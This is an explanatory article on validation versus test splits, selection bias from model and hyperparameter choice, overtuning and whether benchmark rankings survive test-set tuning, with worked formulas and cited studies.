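# Reporting validation scores as test results, and tuning baselines fairly in robustness comparisons

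## What are the training, validation and test sets for?

In supervised machine learning, a program learns a task from examples paired with the right answer, such as photographs labelled with the object in each. The fitted program is called a *model*. People mostly want to know how often it will be right on examples that were not used to build it. Researchers cannot observe this directly, so they keep back some of their labelled data, run the model on it and report the share of correct answers.

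Researchers usually divide the data three ways. The *training set* is the data the model learns from. The *validation split*, which many papers call the development set, is held-out data for choosing between models, settings or saved versions of a model. The *test set* is held-out data used only to estimate the performance of a model that the researcher has already chosen.

Keeping these sets separate matters because of how researchers judge progress. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), they judge a new algorithm largely by whether it beats the best earlier result on a benchmark, a shared dataset with an agreed way of scoring. The winning margin is often small, so a little extra accuracy from a misused split can make an ordinary method look like an advance.

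### From data to a reported number

Suppose a researcher works with CIFAR-10, a public collection of 60,000 tiny colour pictures in ten classes, such as frogs, trucks and ships. It comes as 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, with no validation split, so she moves 5,000 of the training images into one and leaves the test images alone.

She then trains a neural network, which contains many adjustable values called parameters. The training algorithm changes them step by step so that the network makes fewer mistakes on the remaining 45,000 images. The error on those images will fall, but possibly for reasons unrelated to how well the network classifies new ones. Seldin (2026), in *Machine Learning*, gives a clear example, a classifier that copies the label of the most similar training example. Its training error is zero (barring identical examples with different labels), because each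 training example is most similar to itself. Neural networks can also reach zero training error. When Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, deliberately trained image classifiers on the test images, every architecture reached exactly 100% accuracy on them.

Some choices lie outside what training adjusts. A *hyperparameter*, as Cho (2025), in *Machine Learning*, uses the word, is anything the researcher can control in order to affect learning: the learning rate (how large a step the training algorithm takes each time), the way she sets the starting parameters, the design of the network itself. Training error is a bad guide here for the same reason as before, and this is where the validation split comes in. She draws, say, thirty combinations of hyperparameters at random, trains a network with each and measures all thirty on the 5,000 validation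 images. Cho writes the whole business as one minimisation inside another, which in simplified form is:

- Learn(D, λ) = the parameters with the lowest error on the training data D, given the hyperparameters λ
- Tune(D, V) = the λ for which Learn(D, λ) has, on average over the randomness of training, the lowest error on the validation data V

She will probably also choose among *checkpoints*, which are copies of a model saved at different points in its training, though this may not feel like a choice. If she saves a copy after each of twenty passes through the data and keeps whichever does best on the validation images, she is choosing among 600 candidates instead of thirty. Copies from the same run resemble one another, so a high score by luck is less likely than it would be among 600 unrelated networks, but it is still possible. Picking one model from several that differ in hyperparameters,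 checkpoint, architecture or random seed (the number that fixes the chance elements of a training run) is called *model selection*.

The winner's validation score tends to overstate how well it will do on new images, because she chose it partly for its results on these particular 5,000. If she had fixed a single network in advance, its validation score would be right on average. Seldin compares selection to picking an archer for a competition by asking each candidate to shoot once. With enough poor archers, one of them will probably hit the bullseye by accident, and that shot is a bad predictor of the archer's next one. *Selection bias* is the amount by which the chosen model's score on the data used to choose it exceeds its expected score on fresh data. It can be trivial or serious, depending on the candidates and the size of the split.

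So she runs the chosen network once on the 10,000 test images and reports the result. (Cho also allows her to first retrain with the winning hyperparameters on the training and validation images together.) The result is an unbiased estimate as long as she doesn't use it to change anything.

It is easy to use the test set for model selection without realizing it. Seldin gives the example of someone who follows the correct procedure with one kind of classifier, dislikes the test result, repeats the procedure with a neural network, and adopts the network because its test error is lower. The network's test error is now biased because the test set was used to choose between the two methods. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) describes the same problem in machine learning competitions, where teams adjust their models in response to a public leaderboard, and their scores keep improving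 while the models' true performance does not.

Seldin advises keeping fresh data "in a locker until the final evaluation moment". According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, statisticians prescribed keeping test data in a vault, but practitioners put their test sets on the internet for everyone to use.

### The name on the file

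A dataset's role therefore depends on how people use it, whatever the file is called. This matters most for two of the best-known benchmarks, whose owners did try to withhold part of the data.

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and in the annual competition built on it, programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. From 2012 to 2014 the competition data consisted of 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) explains that publishing the test labels would have left too much room for overfitting to the test data, and that it was infeasible for the organisers to run every entrant's software at that scale. They released the test images, withheld the labels (except those for 2010) and scored the predictions that teams sent in. After the competition they ran a server that limited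 each team to two submissions a week, to discourage tuning on the test data.

The precaution protected ImageNet's test labels, but research largely moved to the validation images. Two submissions a week is presumably not much use to someone comparing dozens of variants, whereas the 50,000 validation images came with labels and could be used without limit. Fregonara and colleagues say that researchers tune on the validation images and also report final results on them because the test labels are withheld. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new ImageNet test set for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) by copying the procedure behind the validation images, because most papers had developed and tested their models on those. They treat "validation" and "test" as interchangeable terms for this dataset. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) states that ImageNet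 has no test set, which is roughly how researchers treat it, although the test files exist. The summary card for ImageNet in *Eval Factsheets* (2025) lists the 1.2 million training images as the "development set", a term that language researchers normally use for the validation split.

GLUE is a set of nine language-understanding tasks. Wang (2018), in *GLUE*, reports that four of its datasets have privately held test data, to ensure the benchmark is used fairly. Only the labels for the training and validation files are public, so researchers who want to score a model on their own machines use the validation file. *EmbBERT* (2025), which presents a language model that runs in under two megabytes of memory, states that it uses the validation set as the test split throughout.

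ImageNet's 50,000 public validation images can serve as a test set if a researcher makes all her choices on a slice of the training images and then scores one model, once, on the validation images. The problem arises when she also uses the validation images to pick the learning rate or the checkpoint. The phrase "ImageNet validation accuracy" covers both cases, so a reader cannot tell from it which one happened.

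### What a reported number is an estimate of

Even when a paper reports 95% accuracy on an untouched test set, it can be unclear what the 95% describes, because a single score can be used to answer quite different questions. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (Raschka, 2018) treats the three tasks in its title as separate, with different techniques for each.

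Read narrowly, it is about how often one trained network, with its parameters fixed, will be right on new examples from the same source. The test set gives both an estimate of this and a margin of error. For accuracy *a* on *N* examples, Cho's approximate interval is *a* ± *Z*√(*a*(1−*a*)/*N*), with *Z* about 2.58 for 99% confidence. At 95% accuracy, the margin is about 0.6 percentage points on 10,000 test examples and 1.8 points on 1,000. The interval accounts for chance in which examples ended up in the test set, but not for selection bias, because the formula is valid only if the test examples had no part in choosing the model.

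Somebody who wants to use the method on their own data will train a new network, so they need to know the expected result of the whole procedure, including the hyperparameter search and the rule for picking a checkpoint. Cho stresses that learning is a random process. Different starting parameters or a different order of examples lead to a different network, and a different training sample changes the result again. Repeating the whole procedure shows how much the results vary. Fregonara and colleagues did this thirty times for each of eight architectures on each of five benchmarks. Every run used newly drawn training, validation and test sets and thirty new hyperparameter configurations, which makes 7,200 trained models per benchmark. Few papers can train that many models, but a score from a single run is weak evidence for claims about a procedure.

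Researchers also use test scores to rank methods, which seems to be the main purpose of most benchmark papers. Fregonara and colleagues compare methods A and B by the probability that A outperforms B, estimated as the share of repeated runs in which it does. A ranking can be right even when every score behind it is wrong. In the best-known example, from Recht and colleagues, accuracy on new test sets fell by 3 to 15 percentage points for CIFAR-10 models and by 11 to 14 for ImageNet models, yet the models finished in almost the same order. AlexNet, an early deep network, dropped from 56.5% to 44.0% on ImageNet and stayed in 64th place, while the model that had ranked first dropped from 82.9% to 72.2% and came third. The essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems concludes from such results that rankings are the main thing benchmarks provide, since absolute scores do not carry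 over even between similar datasets.

A ranking based on uninflated scores can also be unreliable, because two scores may be so close that another random seed would reverse their order. Inflating every method's score by the same amount leaves the ranking unchanged, but inflating only one method's score can change it.

### When the new data are different

Everything so far assumes that fresh examples resemble the old ones. Research on robustness drops that assumption, in three main ways.

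*Distribution shift* is a systematic difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on, as when a hospital uses a diagnostic model on scans from a new type of machine. The difference can be slight. Recht and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could. They attribute the drop in accuracy on the new sets mainly to somewhat harder images, and consider years of tuning on the old test sets an unlikely explanation.

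*Adversarial inputs* are inputs that an attacker has altered to cause a mistake, usually within a set limit, such as a maximum change to each pixel of an image. *Robust error* is the share of test inputs a model gets wrong when an attacker may alter each one within that limit. Since nobody can try every permitted alteration, researchers typically estimate robust error by running particular attacks, and a weak attack gives an estimate that is too low.

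*Worst-group accuracy* is a model's lowest accuracy on any predefined group of examples. A bird classifier may do well on average but badly on the few waterbirds photographed over land, if nearly all the waterbirds in its training data appeared over water.

The choice of validation data is contentious in all of these settings. Ordinary held-out data may be a poor guide to performance under the harder condition, but someone using the method might never have validation data from that condition.

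Disputes about such results raise two questions: whether a score from a split used in selection may stand as test performance, and how *baselines*, the existing or simple methods a new one is compared with, must be treated for a comparison to be fair. In robustness work the usual baseline is *empirical risk minimization* (ERM), ordinary training that minimises average error on the training data. If a researcher tries a hundred configurations of a new method and only one of ERM, part of the measured difference will reflect the extra tuning. The effect of tuning can be large. Fregonara and colleagues point to a 2021 result in which tuning only the learning rate, the batch size (how many examples go into each training step) and the weight decay (a penalty on large parameters) produced a baseline that outperformed several specialised methods.

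Tuning on the test set also affects later comparisons between methods. A researcher who tunes on a proper validation split puts her own method at a disadvantage if she compares it with a published score that came from tuning on the test set. Fregonara and colleagues call that comparison unfair and note that it makes her paper harder to publish.

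## How much does choosing a model on a split inflate its score there?

The inflation depends mainly on how much the candidates really differ and on how noisily the split measures them. Take again the researcher who keeps whichever of her networks scores highest on the validation images. Each network has a true accuracy, meaning the share of all possible new images it would classify correctly, but she cannot observe it. What she sees is:

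score = true accuracy + sampling noise

The true accuracies of her networks vary around an average with standard deviation *s*. The noise comes from which images happened to land in the split. It has mean zero and standard deviation *e* = √(*a*(1−*a*)/*n*), the formula from the margin of error for a single network, where *a* is now the true accuracy and *n* is the number of images in the split. We assume for now that the true accuracies and the noise are normally distributed, and that the noise is independent from one network to the next.

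Variances of independent quantities add, so the scores have a standard deviation of √(*s*² + *e*²). She keeps the highest of *k* scores. On average, the highest of *k* draws from a normal distribution lies *c*(*k*) standard deviations above the mean, where *c*(*k*) is the expected maximum of *k* standard normal draws. Bajgar, Kadlec and Kleindienst (2018), in *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance*, used the same expression when criticising papers that report only their best training run. They give *c*(*k*) as 1.163 for five draws and 1.539 for ten.

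A network can score highly because it is good or because it is lucky, and on average the credit divides in proportion to the two variances. So a share *s*²/(*s*² + *e*²) of the winner's lead is real, and the rest disappears on fresh images:

- lead of the winner's score over the average candidate = *c*(*k*) × √(*s*² + *e*²)
- real part = *c*(*k*) × *s*²/√(*s*² + *e*²)
- selection bias = *c*(*k*) × *e*²/√(*s*² + *e*²)

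*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) derives a slightly more general version for systems in which a language model rewrites its own instructions and keeps the best-scoring rewrite. The paper points out that this is the breeder's equation from genetics. When a farmer breeds from the best animals, the offspring get only the heritable share of their parents' advantage.

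Suppose the average network has a true accuracy of 80% and the split has 6,400 images, so *e* is √(0.8 × 0.2/6,400), or 0.5 percentage points. Suppose also that *s* is 1 point and the researcher tries thirty networks, so *c* is about 2.04. On average, the best score will be 2.04 × √1.25, or about 2.3 points, above the average network's. Four fifths of that gap, about 1.8 points, is a real difference in accuracy. She reports roughly 82.3% for a network whose true accuracy is about 81.8%.

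An error of half a point may sound harmless. But when Bajgar and colleagues lined up successive published results on CIFAR-100, an image benchmark with 100 classes, the median step from one to the next was 0.86 points. Selection bias could account for half of such an advance if the earlier result was free of it. (Whether the order of methods changes when every score has the same kind of bias is a separate question, for which Fregonara and colleagues trained 36,000 models.)

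### Candidates, items and shared mistakes

The table applies the formula to other cases, keeping *s* at 1 point and average accuracy at 80%. The last three columns are in percentage points.

| Candidates | Items in the split | Winner's lead | Real part | Selection bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6,400 | 1.72 | 1.38 | 0.34 |
| 30 | 6,400 | 2.28 | 1.83 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 6,400 | 2.80 | 2.24 | 0.56 |
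| 1,000 | 6,400 | 3.62 | 2.90 | 0.72 |
| 30 | 400 | 4.57 | 0.91 | 3.65 |
| 30 | 1,600 | 2.89 | 1.44 | 1.44 |
| 30 | 25,600 | 2.11 | 1.98 | 0.12 |

The size of the split affects the bias much more than the number of candidates does. Going from thirty networks to a thousand adds about a quarter of a point to the bias and a full point of real accuracy. With 400 items, the winner's lead looks twice as large as with 6,400, but the winning network is actually worse because the choice depends mostly on noise.

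The bias also depends on how much the candidates differ in true accuracy. If all thirty networks were equally accurate, *s* would be zero, and the whole lead (about 1 point with 6,400 items) would be luck. De la Pena, Lin and de la Peña (2026) analyse this case for models that share one validation set in *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks*. They show that for large splits the average bias shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, however the models' errors correlate, so halving it takes four times as many items. They also prove that real differences between the models can only reduce the amount by which the winner's score is expected to exceed the best model's true accuracy. In the table, where the networks do differ, the bias falls by more than half each time the split quadruples.

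Real hyperparameter searches often violate the normal assumption in a way that makes the formula understate how much of the winner's lead is bias. Many settings fail badly, and the decent ones score close together near the top. Suppose twenty of the thirty networks fail badly and the true accuracies of the other ten have a standard deviation of only 0.2 points. The failed networks increase *s*, but none of them would be selected. Among the other ten, the winner leads the average by about 0.8 points, of which 0.7 is bias. Hu and Tang had a version of this problem in their own data, where a few rewrites were catastrophic and the normal formula overstated how much of the winner's lead was real.

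The assumption of independent noise, by contrast, overstates the bias. All the candidates are scored on the same items, so an unusually easy batch of images raises every score together. This shared noise doesn't affect which network is selected. Hu and Tang therefore split *e*² into a shared part and a part specific to each candidate, and use only the second part in the formula for the bias. If half the noise variance in the worked example is shared, the bias falls from 0.46 points to 0.24.

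Models usually share errors. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, measured how often pairs drawn from 66 ImageNet classifiers were both right or both wrong about an image. The average was 85%, compared with the 62% expected from their accuracies if their errors were independent. Networks from large hyperparameter searches on CIFAR-10 were also very similar to one another.

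Hu and Tang tested the formula, with its allowance for shared noise, on Qwen language models that rewrote the instructions for their own tasks. They also scored every rewrite on 600 held-out items. They divided those items in two, picked the best rewrite of each round on one part and measured how much of its lead remained on the other. Across nine settings and between 8 and 256 selection items, the share that remained differed from the predicted share by 0.064 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. With 16 selection items, the winner kept between 1% and 51% of its lead.

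The systems also ran for many rounds on the same selection items, which is a harder case because each round starts from the previous winner. Hu and Tang found that systems choosing on only 16 items ended up reporting scores 13 to 20 points higher than they achieved on held-out data. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

### The worst case

The formula gives an average, and a researcher may want a guarantee instead. The usual one starts from a single network fixed in advance. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, the chance that its score is off by ε or more is at most 2·exp(−2*n*ε²). With *N* networks, the chance that at least one score is off by that much is at most *N* times as large. Setting 2*N*·exp(−2*n*ε²) equal to a tolerable failure probability δ and solving for ε gives the bound:

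With probability at least 1−δ, every candidate's score is within √(ln(2*N*/δ)/(2*n*)) of its true accuracy.

This bound covers every candidate at once, so it covers the winner, whichever that is. Seldin, who proves the one-sided version, stresses that the bound depends on the number of candidates only through its logarithm. For 6,400 images and δ = 0.05, the margin is 1.7 points for one network, 2.4 for thirty, 2.9 for a thousand and 3.7 for a million.

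The bound therefore gives a margin of 2.4 points for thirty networks, while the average bias in the worked example was 0.46 points. The margin is larger partly because it has to hold for all thirty networks at once, in both directions, in 95% of cases. But the bound is also loose. Hoeffding's inequality ignores the networks' accuracy, so it has to allow for the noisiest case, a classifier that is right half the time. Adding up the failure probabilities also overstates the chance of at least one failure when failures coincide, as they often do when networks make the same mistakes.

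For ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and a margin of one point, the formula above covers about 550 models. Mania and colleagues raised that to 257,397 by calculating the probabilities exactly for models with 75.6% accuracy, while still adding them up as if failures never overlapped. When they also accounted for the similarity between models, the number roughly quadrupled.

The bound applies only if the researcher fixes her candidates before she sees any scores, not if she designs each network in light of earlier results. Mania and colleagues describe a simple strategy, much like combining whichever models happened to do well, that can bias the score by as much as √(*k*/*n*). For thirty networks and 6,400 images, that is nearly 7 points. Nobody seems to have observed a bias that large on the popular benchmarks, and Recht and colleagues found little sign of it when they built new test sets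 for ImageNet and CIFAR-10.

Inflation can still be very large when the set of candidates is rich enough. Seldin imagines predicting from a student's ID number whether they were born on an even or an odd day. The candidates are all the ways of assigning "even" or "odd" to 2*n* students, and the data are the birthdays of *n* students drawn at random. Some candidate will fit every observed birthday. It can only guess for the other students, who make up at least half of the total, so its expected error is at least 25%.

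### Choices that people forget to count

The *k* in the formula includes every version whose score could have affected the choice, even if the researcher doesn't think of it as a candidate. Sauer, Boulesteix and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters*, give the example of preprocessing, such as how to fill in missing values or which variables to keep. People who apply machine learning in other fields often try a few options by hand and keep what works, without realising that this is hyperparameter tuning. They are therefore unlikely to report it or allow for it when they evaluate the model.

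Even with a single new version, the score is inflated on average if the researcher adopts it only when it beats the old one. Hu and Tang work out a case in which a change makes a model worse by one standard deviation of the noise. Usually the new version will score lower and she will drop it. When she does adopt it, the measured gain exceeds the true change by about 1.5 standard deviations on average.

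Random seeds are perhaps the clearest case, because nobody expects one seed to be generally better than another. Yet Fregonara and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment in which Picard tried up to 10,000 seeds on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and easily found some that did much better or worse than the rest, although the typical variation was low. For 10,000 draws, *c* is about 3.85.

Bajgar and colleagues measured how well a seed's validation accuracy predicts its test accuracy. They trained one image classifier 74 times and one reading-comprehension model 370 times, changing only the random elements of training. The rank correlation between validation and test accuracy was only 0.10 for one model and 0.18 for the other. When they also varied the reading model's hyperparameters at random, the correlation rose to 0.83. If the validation and test sets are equally large, this correlation is roughly the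 real share in the formula. That would mean luck accounts for over 80% of the lead gained by picking a seed, but less than 20% of the lead gained by picking hyperparameters.

The small part of a chosen seed's lead that is real belongs to one trained network, and anyone who retrains the method on their own data will draw a new seed and lose it. The entire lead from picking a seed is therefore spurious as evidence about the method. Real gains from hyperparameters do carry over, so methods with unequal tuning budgets are hard to compare even on clean test data. The reading model's expected test accuracy rose from 61.3% for a single training run with random hyperparameters to 63.3% for the best of five runs on the validation set, and to 63.5% for the best of twenty.

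Checkpoints from the same training run resemble each other, so little of the noise in their scores is specific to any one checkpoint, and choosing the highest-scoring one can inflate its score only slightly. Late in training, however, their true accuracies are also nearly equal, so much of the small difference between their scores may still be noise.

What a researcher measures on the validation split to pick a checkpoint matters a good deal. Common choices are the loss that training minimises and the metric the paper will report. In *Don't stop me now*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) compared such criteria on 26 tabular datasets with small networks, and on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet with ResNet-50, a standard image network. For each run, they calculated how far the chosen checkpoint's test result fell short of the best test result at any point in that run, as a percentage of the best.

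When training ran to its planned end and the criterion was used only to pick a checkpoint afterwards, choosing by the reported metric usually worked well. Among image networks trained with cross-entropy, the most common loss for classification, one run in twenty fell short by more than 18% in accuracy when the checkpoint was chosen by cross-entropy on the validation images. When it was chosen by validation accuracy, the corresponding shortfall was under 2%. Apicella and colleagues cite an earlier finding that may explain part of this difference. A few examples with extremely large losses can raise the average validation loss while accuracy holds steady or improves.

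Many researchers also use the validation score to decide when to stop training, typically once it has failed to improve for a set number of passes through the data. Setting that number to twenty changed the ranking of the criteria. On the tabular data, the target was often macro-F1, a score that gives rare classes the same weight as common ones. For networks trained with cross-entropy, the shortfall at the same one-in-twenty mark after full training was 17% when choosing by macro-F1 and 31% when choosing by cross-entropy. With early stopping, the shortfalls were 43% and 34%. Presumably a metric that counts right and wrong answers on a small split moves in steps, so twenty passes without a strict improvement are not unusual, and training ends too soon. Cross-entropy was not a safe choice everywhere either, and no criterion was best across all losses, metrics and datasets.

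The size of these shortfalls should be read with some caution. The best test result in a run of up to 20,000 passes is the maximum of many noisy scores, and the test portion of the smallest tabular datasets was about 100 examples, so even an ideal criterion would seem to fall short of it. The differences between criteria are more trustworthy than the absolute figures, though Apicella and colleagues did not vary the size of the validation split separately and tested only one deep architecture.

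### When more searching picks a worse model

Although selection inflates the winner's score, the search still improves the chosen model on average. The real part of the winner's lead grows with *c*(*k*), so under the formula's assumptions, extra candidates never lower the winner's expected true accuracy. In any one search, however, a mediocre configuration can score well by luck and displace a better one that the researcher had already found.

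Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, distinguish overtuning from inflated reporting. At every point in a search, the current favourite is the configuration with the best validation score so far. Overtuning is the test error of the current favourite minus the lowest test error of any favourite up to that point. They call the gap between the current favourite's test error and its validation error meta-overfitting.

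Suppose the first configuration has a test error of 20%. After ten trials, the configuration with the lowest validation error has a test error of 17%. After a hundred trials, a different configuration has the lowest validation error, 15.5%, and its test error is 18%. The reported validation error is 2.5 points too optimistic. Overtuning is 1 point, because the configuration selected after ten trials had a lower test error, 17%. Schneider and colleagues divide overtuning by the largest improvement in test error during the search, here 3 points, to get a relative overtuning of one third. A value above 1 means that the search ended with a configuration worse than its first.

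A reported score can be inflated without any overtuning. If every configuration's validation score were 2 points too high, their order would be unchanged and the search would still pick the right one. If overtuning does lead the search to pick a worse model, fresh test data (or, failing that, nested cross-validation or a statistical correction) can correct the reported score, but the researcher still has the worse model.

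Schneider and colleagues examined how common overtuning is by reanalysing seven large published collections of tuning experiments that recorded both validation and test performance. The collections used random search or a fixed grid of settings, which can be sampled to simulate random search. About 60% of the searches showed no overtuning, and 70% had relative overtuning below 0.1. In about 10%, the search ended with a configuration that did worse on test data than the default or the first one tried.

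That 10% covers only runs whose test performance improved by at least 0.001. Schneider and colleagues left out the rest, about 38.5% of the total, because the ratio becomes unstable when a search hardly improves on its starting point. Some of the excluded runs probably also ended worse than they began. The 60% figure may be somewhat too high, because the overtuning measure compares the final choice with the best of several noisy test results, which will sometimes show a loss where there was none.

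The rates also differed widely between collections. One had almost no overtuning, while in two others it affected more than half the searches, and over 15% of searches ended worse than they started. To see why, Schneider and colleagues examined 14,400 random searches of 500 configurations each, on ten classification problems with 500 to 5,000 examples. Having 5,000 examples instead of 500 cut the odds of overtuning by almost half. Replacing a single validation split with repeated cross-validation, which averages scores over many different splits of the same data, cut them by more than a third. Both results are as expected, since both changes make the validation score less noisy. Longer searches raised the odds, though the effect levelled off. The odds for CatBoost, a flexible method based on decision trees, were five times those for a simple linear model.

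Bayesian optimisation, which uses the scores so far to choose the next configuration, overtuned slightly more often than random search but by less when it did. The smaller amount is surprising, because a method guided by noisy scores might be expected to overtune more. Schneider and colleagues suggest that the statistical model Bayesian optimisation fits to the scores may smooth out some of the noise.

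Searches can also go wrong when most new candidates are worse than the current one. In Hu and Tang's experiments, only 4% to 39% of rewrites after the first rewrite of a simple instruction were improvements. They prove that if every proposal is equally harmful and each round uses fresh selection items, a system that accepts any apparent gain will get steadily worse while reporting progress every time. Their early runs showed such a decline, but their larger, preregistered study did not.

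On some tuning problems, choosing a model on a validation split inflates its score there very little. In *Simple Meta-Learning for HPO and CASH Using Performance Representations* (2026), which compares methods for choosing learning algorithms and their hyperparameters, the gap to the best known configuration shrank on validation and test data together, and the two curves differed only slightly late in the search. When the search covered only hyperparameters, both curves stopped improving at the same time, apparently because the limited search space contained no better configurations.

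## Do rankings survive when everyone tunes on the same test set?

Much published work is *test-tuned*, meaning that the researchers chose the model on the same data they used for the reported result. Such work ranks methods correctly only if selection bias raises all their scores by about the same amount. Fregonara and colleagues give several examples of test-tuning. The official PyTorch training script for ImageNet scores the network on the validation images after every pass through the training data and keeps the best checkpoint. The developers of RoBERTa, a widely used language model, kept the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on GLUE's validation data and reported that accuracy.

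### Two ways to choose among thirty networks

To find out what test-tuning does to a ranking, Fregonara and colleagues scored each run's thirty networks on a validation set and on a test set of equal size. They then chose a winner twice, once by validation accuracy and once by test accuracy, and compared the two winners on the test set:

inflation = test accuracy of the network with the best test score − test accuracy of the network with the best validation score

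Both winners come from the same thirty networks, so any difference between them is due to the selection rule. The difference is never negative, and it was zero in 48% of the CIFAR-10 runs, nearly always because both rules picked the same network.

This difference is also an estimate of selection bias. In each run, the validation and test sets are random halves of the same leftover data, so the two winners should be equally good on average, and any lead the test-tuned winner has on the test set is luck. Results on CIFAR-10.1, a set of 2,000 newly collected images, are consistent with this. The validation-tuned networks averaged 86.16% and the test-tuned ones 86.12%. Tuning on the test set overstated the networks' accuracy but did not make them noticeably worse.

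Besides CIFAR-10, the experiment used MNIST-1D, a set of artificial signals modelled on handwritten digits, and three GLUE tasks. The tasks are to judge whether one sentence follows from another (RTE), whether two sentences are paraphrases (MRPC), and whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA). In the table, the inflation and the run-to-run standard deviation are averages over the eight architectures, in percentage points. The last two columns give the number of architectures, out of eight, that move up the ranking.

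| Benchmark | Test items (approx.) | Inflation | Run-to-run standard deviation | Move up if only they are test-tuned | Move up if all are test-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1D | 736 | 1.13 | 2.18 | 3 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 11,040 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 |
| RTE | 509 | 1.80 | 2.26 | 5 | 0 |
| MRPC | 750 | 1.28 | 1.34 | 5 | 1 |
| CoLA | 1,763 | 0.62 | 0.88 | 4 | 1 |

The smallest test set has the most inflation and the largest has the least, which is consistent with the selection-bias formula. Tuning on the test set gave a detectable advantage with only three configurations to choose from on every benchmark except CIFAR-10, where it took about fifteen.

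For 35 of the 40 architecture-benchmark pairs, the average inflation was smaller than the standard deviation of the validation-tuned score across the thirty runs. The exceptions were four architectures on MRPC and one on RTE. Fregonara and colleagues conclude that tuning on the test set changes a score about as much as rerunning the experiment with different data and starting parameters.

I put less weight on that comparison than on the others in the study, because averaging over repeated runs reduces run-to-run variation but not the inflation, which always raises scores. Part of the variation also comes from drawing a new test set for each run. On a public benchmark everyone shares one test set, so the differences between methods are probably less noisy than these standard deviations suggest.

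### One test-tuned entry, or all of them

The ranking depends on which architectures are tuned on the test set. The first comparison used the test-tuned score for one architecture at a time and validation-tuned scores for the other seven. Of the 40 entries, 18 moved up at least one place. On MNIST-1D, for instance, test-tuning raised the third-ranked network's accuracy from 63.58% to 64.75%, which moved it to first place, ahead of networks at 64.25% and 64.59%.

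A case from drug discovery shows the same thing on live leaderboards. The Therapeutics Data Commons has 22 leaderboards, all with public test data, for models that predict a compound's absorption, distribution, metabolism, excretion and toxicity (ADMET). In *An End-User Audit of Reproducibility, Data Leakage, and Overfitting*, Koleiev, Stratiichuk and colleagues (2026) built two versions of a decision-tree model for each leaderboard. For one, they chose the input features and then the hyperparameters by cross-validation on the training data. For the other, they ran the same two steps on the test data. The version tuned on the test data had substantially better scores and ranks, and Fregonara and colleagues describe it as climbing into the top ranks.

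This is a stronger form of test-tuning than picking the best of thirty random configurations. The search covered 23 types of molecular fingerprint as well as the hyperparameters, and each step built on the scores from earlier ones. Several of the researchers work for Receptor.AI, whose own models compete on these leaderboards, though that seems to matter little for a demonstration of deliberate cheating. The leaderboards had other problems too. Only three of the ten leading models in the audit ran from their published code, passed the checks for leakage and tuning, and reproduced their reported results.

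In the second comparison, Fregonara and colleagues used the test-tuned score for every architecture. The ranking stayed the same on three benchmarks, two adjacent architectures swapped places on each of the other two, and the winner was the same on all five. ELECTRA-small overtook MobileBERT on MRPC, where they were originally 0.30 points apart, and DistilBERT overtook XLNet on CoLA, where the original gap was 0.14 points. Both gaps are far smaller than the run-to-run standard deviation, so the original order within each pair meant very little.

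The inflation was not perfectly uniform. On RTE, the weakest model, DistilBERT, gained 2.81 points from test-tuning and the strongest, RoBERTa, gained 1.26, which narrowed the gap between them from 14.6 points to 13.0. A shift of this size doesn't affect the ranking of models that are far apart, but it could matter when a paper claims an improvement of a point or less over a weaker baseline.

These rankings are averages over thirty runs, and few papers have that many. Within a single run, tuning all eight architectures on the test set instead of the validation set reversed the order of 1.0 (CIFAR-10) to 3.6 (MRPC) of the 28 pairs on average. But two runs that both tuned on the validation set disagreed on 2.5 to 7.2 pairs. Someone who ranks close competitors on one run each will get part of the order wrong whichever set they tune on.

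### Where the result may not carry over

CIFAR-10 provides little evidence that tuning on the test set preserves rankings. The eight architectures there score between 92.3% and 95.4%, and the inflation is about a tenth of a point, so it could hardly have reordered them. Fregonara and colleagues make the same point. The evidence comes from the other four benchmarks, which are small.

Every architecture also had the same tuning budget, and I think this is the condition that real comparisons violate most often. Under the selection-bias formula, the 1.80 points of inflation on RTE with thirty configurations would be roughly 1.0 with five and 2.2 with a hundred. A method tuned over a hundred configurations would therefore gain about 1.2 points by luck over one tuned over five, besides any real benefit from the longer search. Three of the seven gaps between neighbouring models on RTE are smaller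 than that.

The configurations were random, so no choice depended on an earlier score. Fregonara and colleagues acknowledge that Bayesian optimisation or manual tuning could overfit more, though they know of no published work that uses either to tune on the test set. In one larger search, with 100 configurations for a single MNIST-1D network and 10,000 test items, the inflation was still detectable and still small compared with the run-to-run noise.

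Finally, the validation and test sets came from the same pool of data. Robustness comparisons are a separate problem because their test data come from different conditions. Selecting on the validation set and selecting on the test set may then favour configurations that really differ in quality, so a researcher who tunes on the test set would gain more than a lucky score.

### Reusing a test set for years

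The ordinary, supposedly clean version of the ADMET model also depended on test scores, though in a smaller and subtler way. Koleiev and colleagues skipped the hyperparameter search on any leaderboard where the model already ranked first after feature selection. They say that they never used test performance for tuning, which is true in the usual sense, but the ranks came from test scores. Luck on the test set could therefore have affected whether the model was tuned further.

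Statisticians call it *adaptive reuse* when each choice depends on earlier scores on the same data. Benchmark research normally works this way. A researcher reads that one design beat another on ImageNet, builds on the winner, and tests the result on the same images. The field can therefore drift towards models that suit those particular images even if no one does anything improper.

The simple bound on selection bias counts candidates that the researcher fixed in advance, so it doesn't hold when she reuses the test set adaptively. In 2015 Cynthia Dwork and colleagues showed how to recover a guarantee by limiting how much information passes from the test data to the researcher. We count every model she could have ended up with, across all the test results she might have seen. The earlier bound then covers her final model, with this count in place of the number of candidates.

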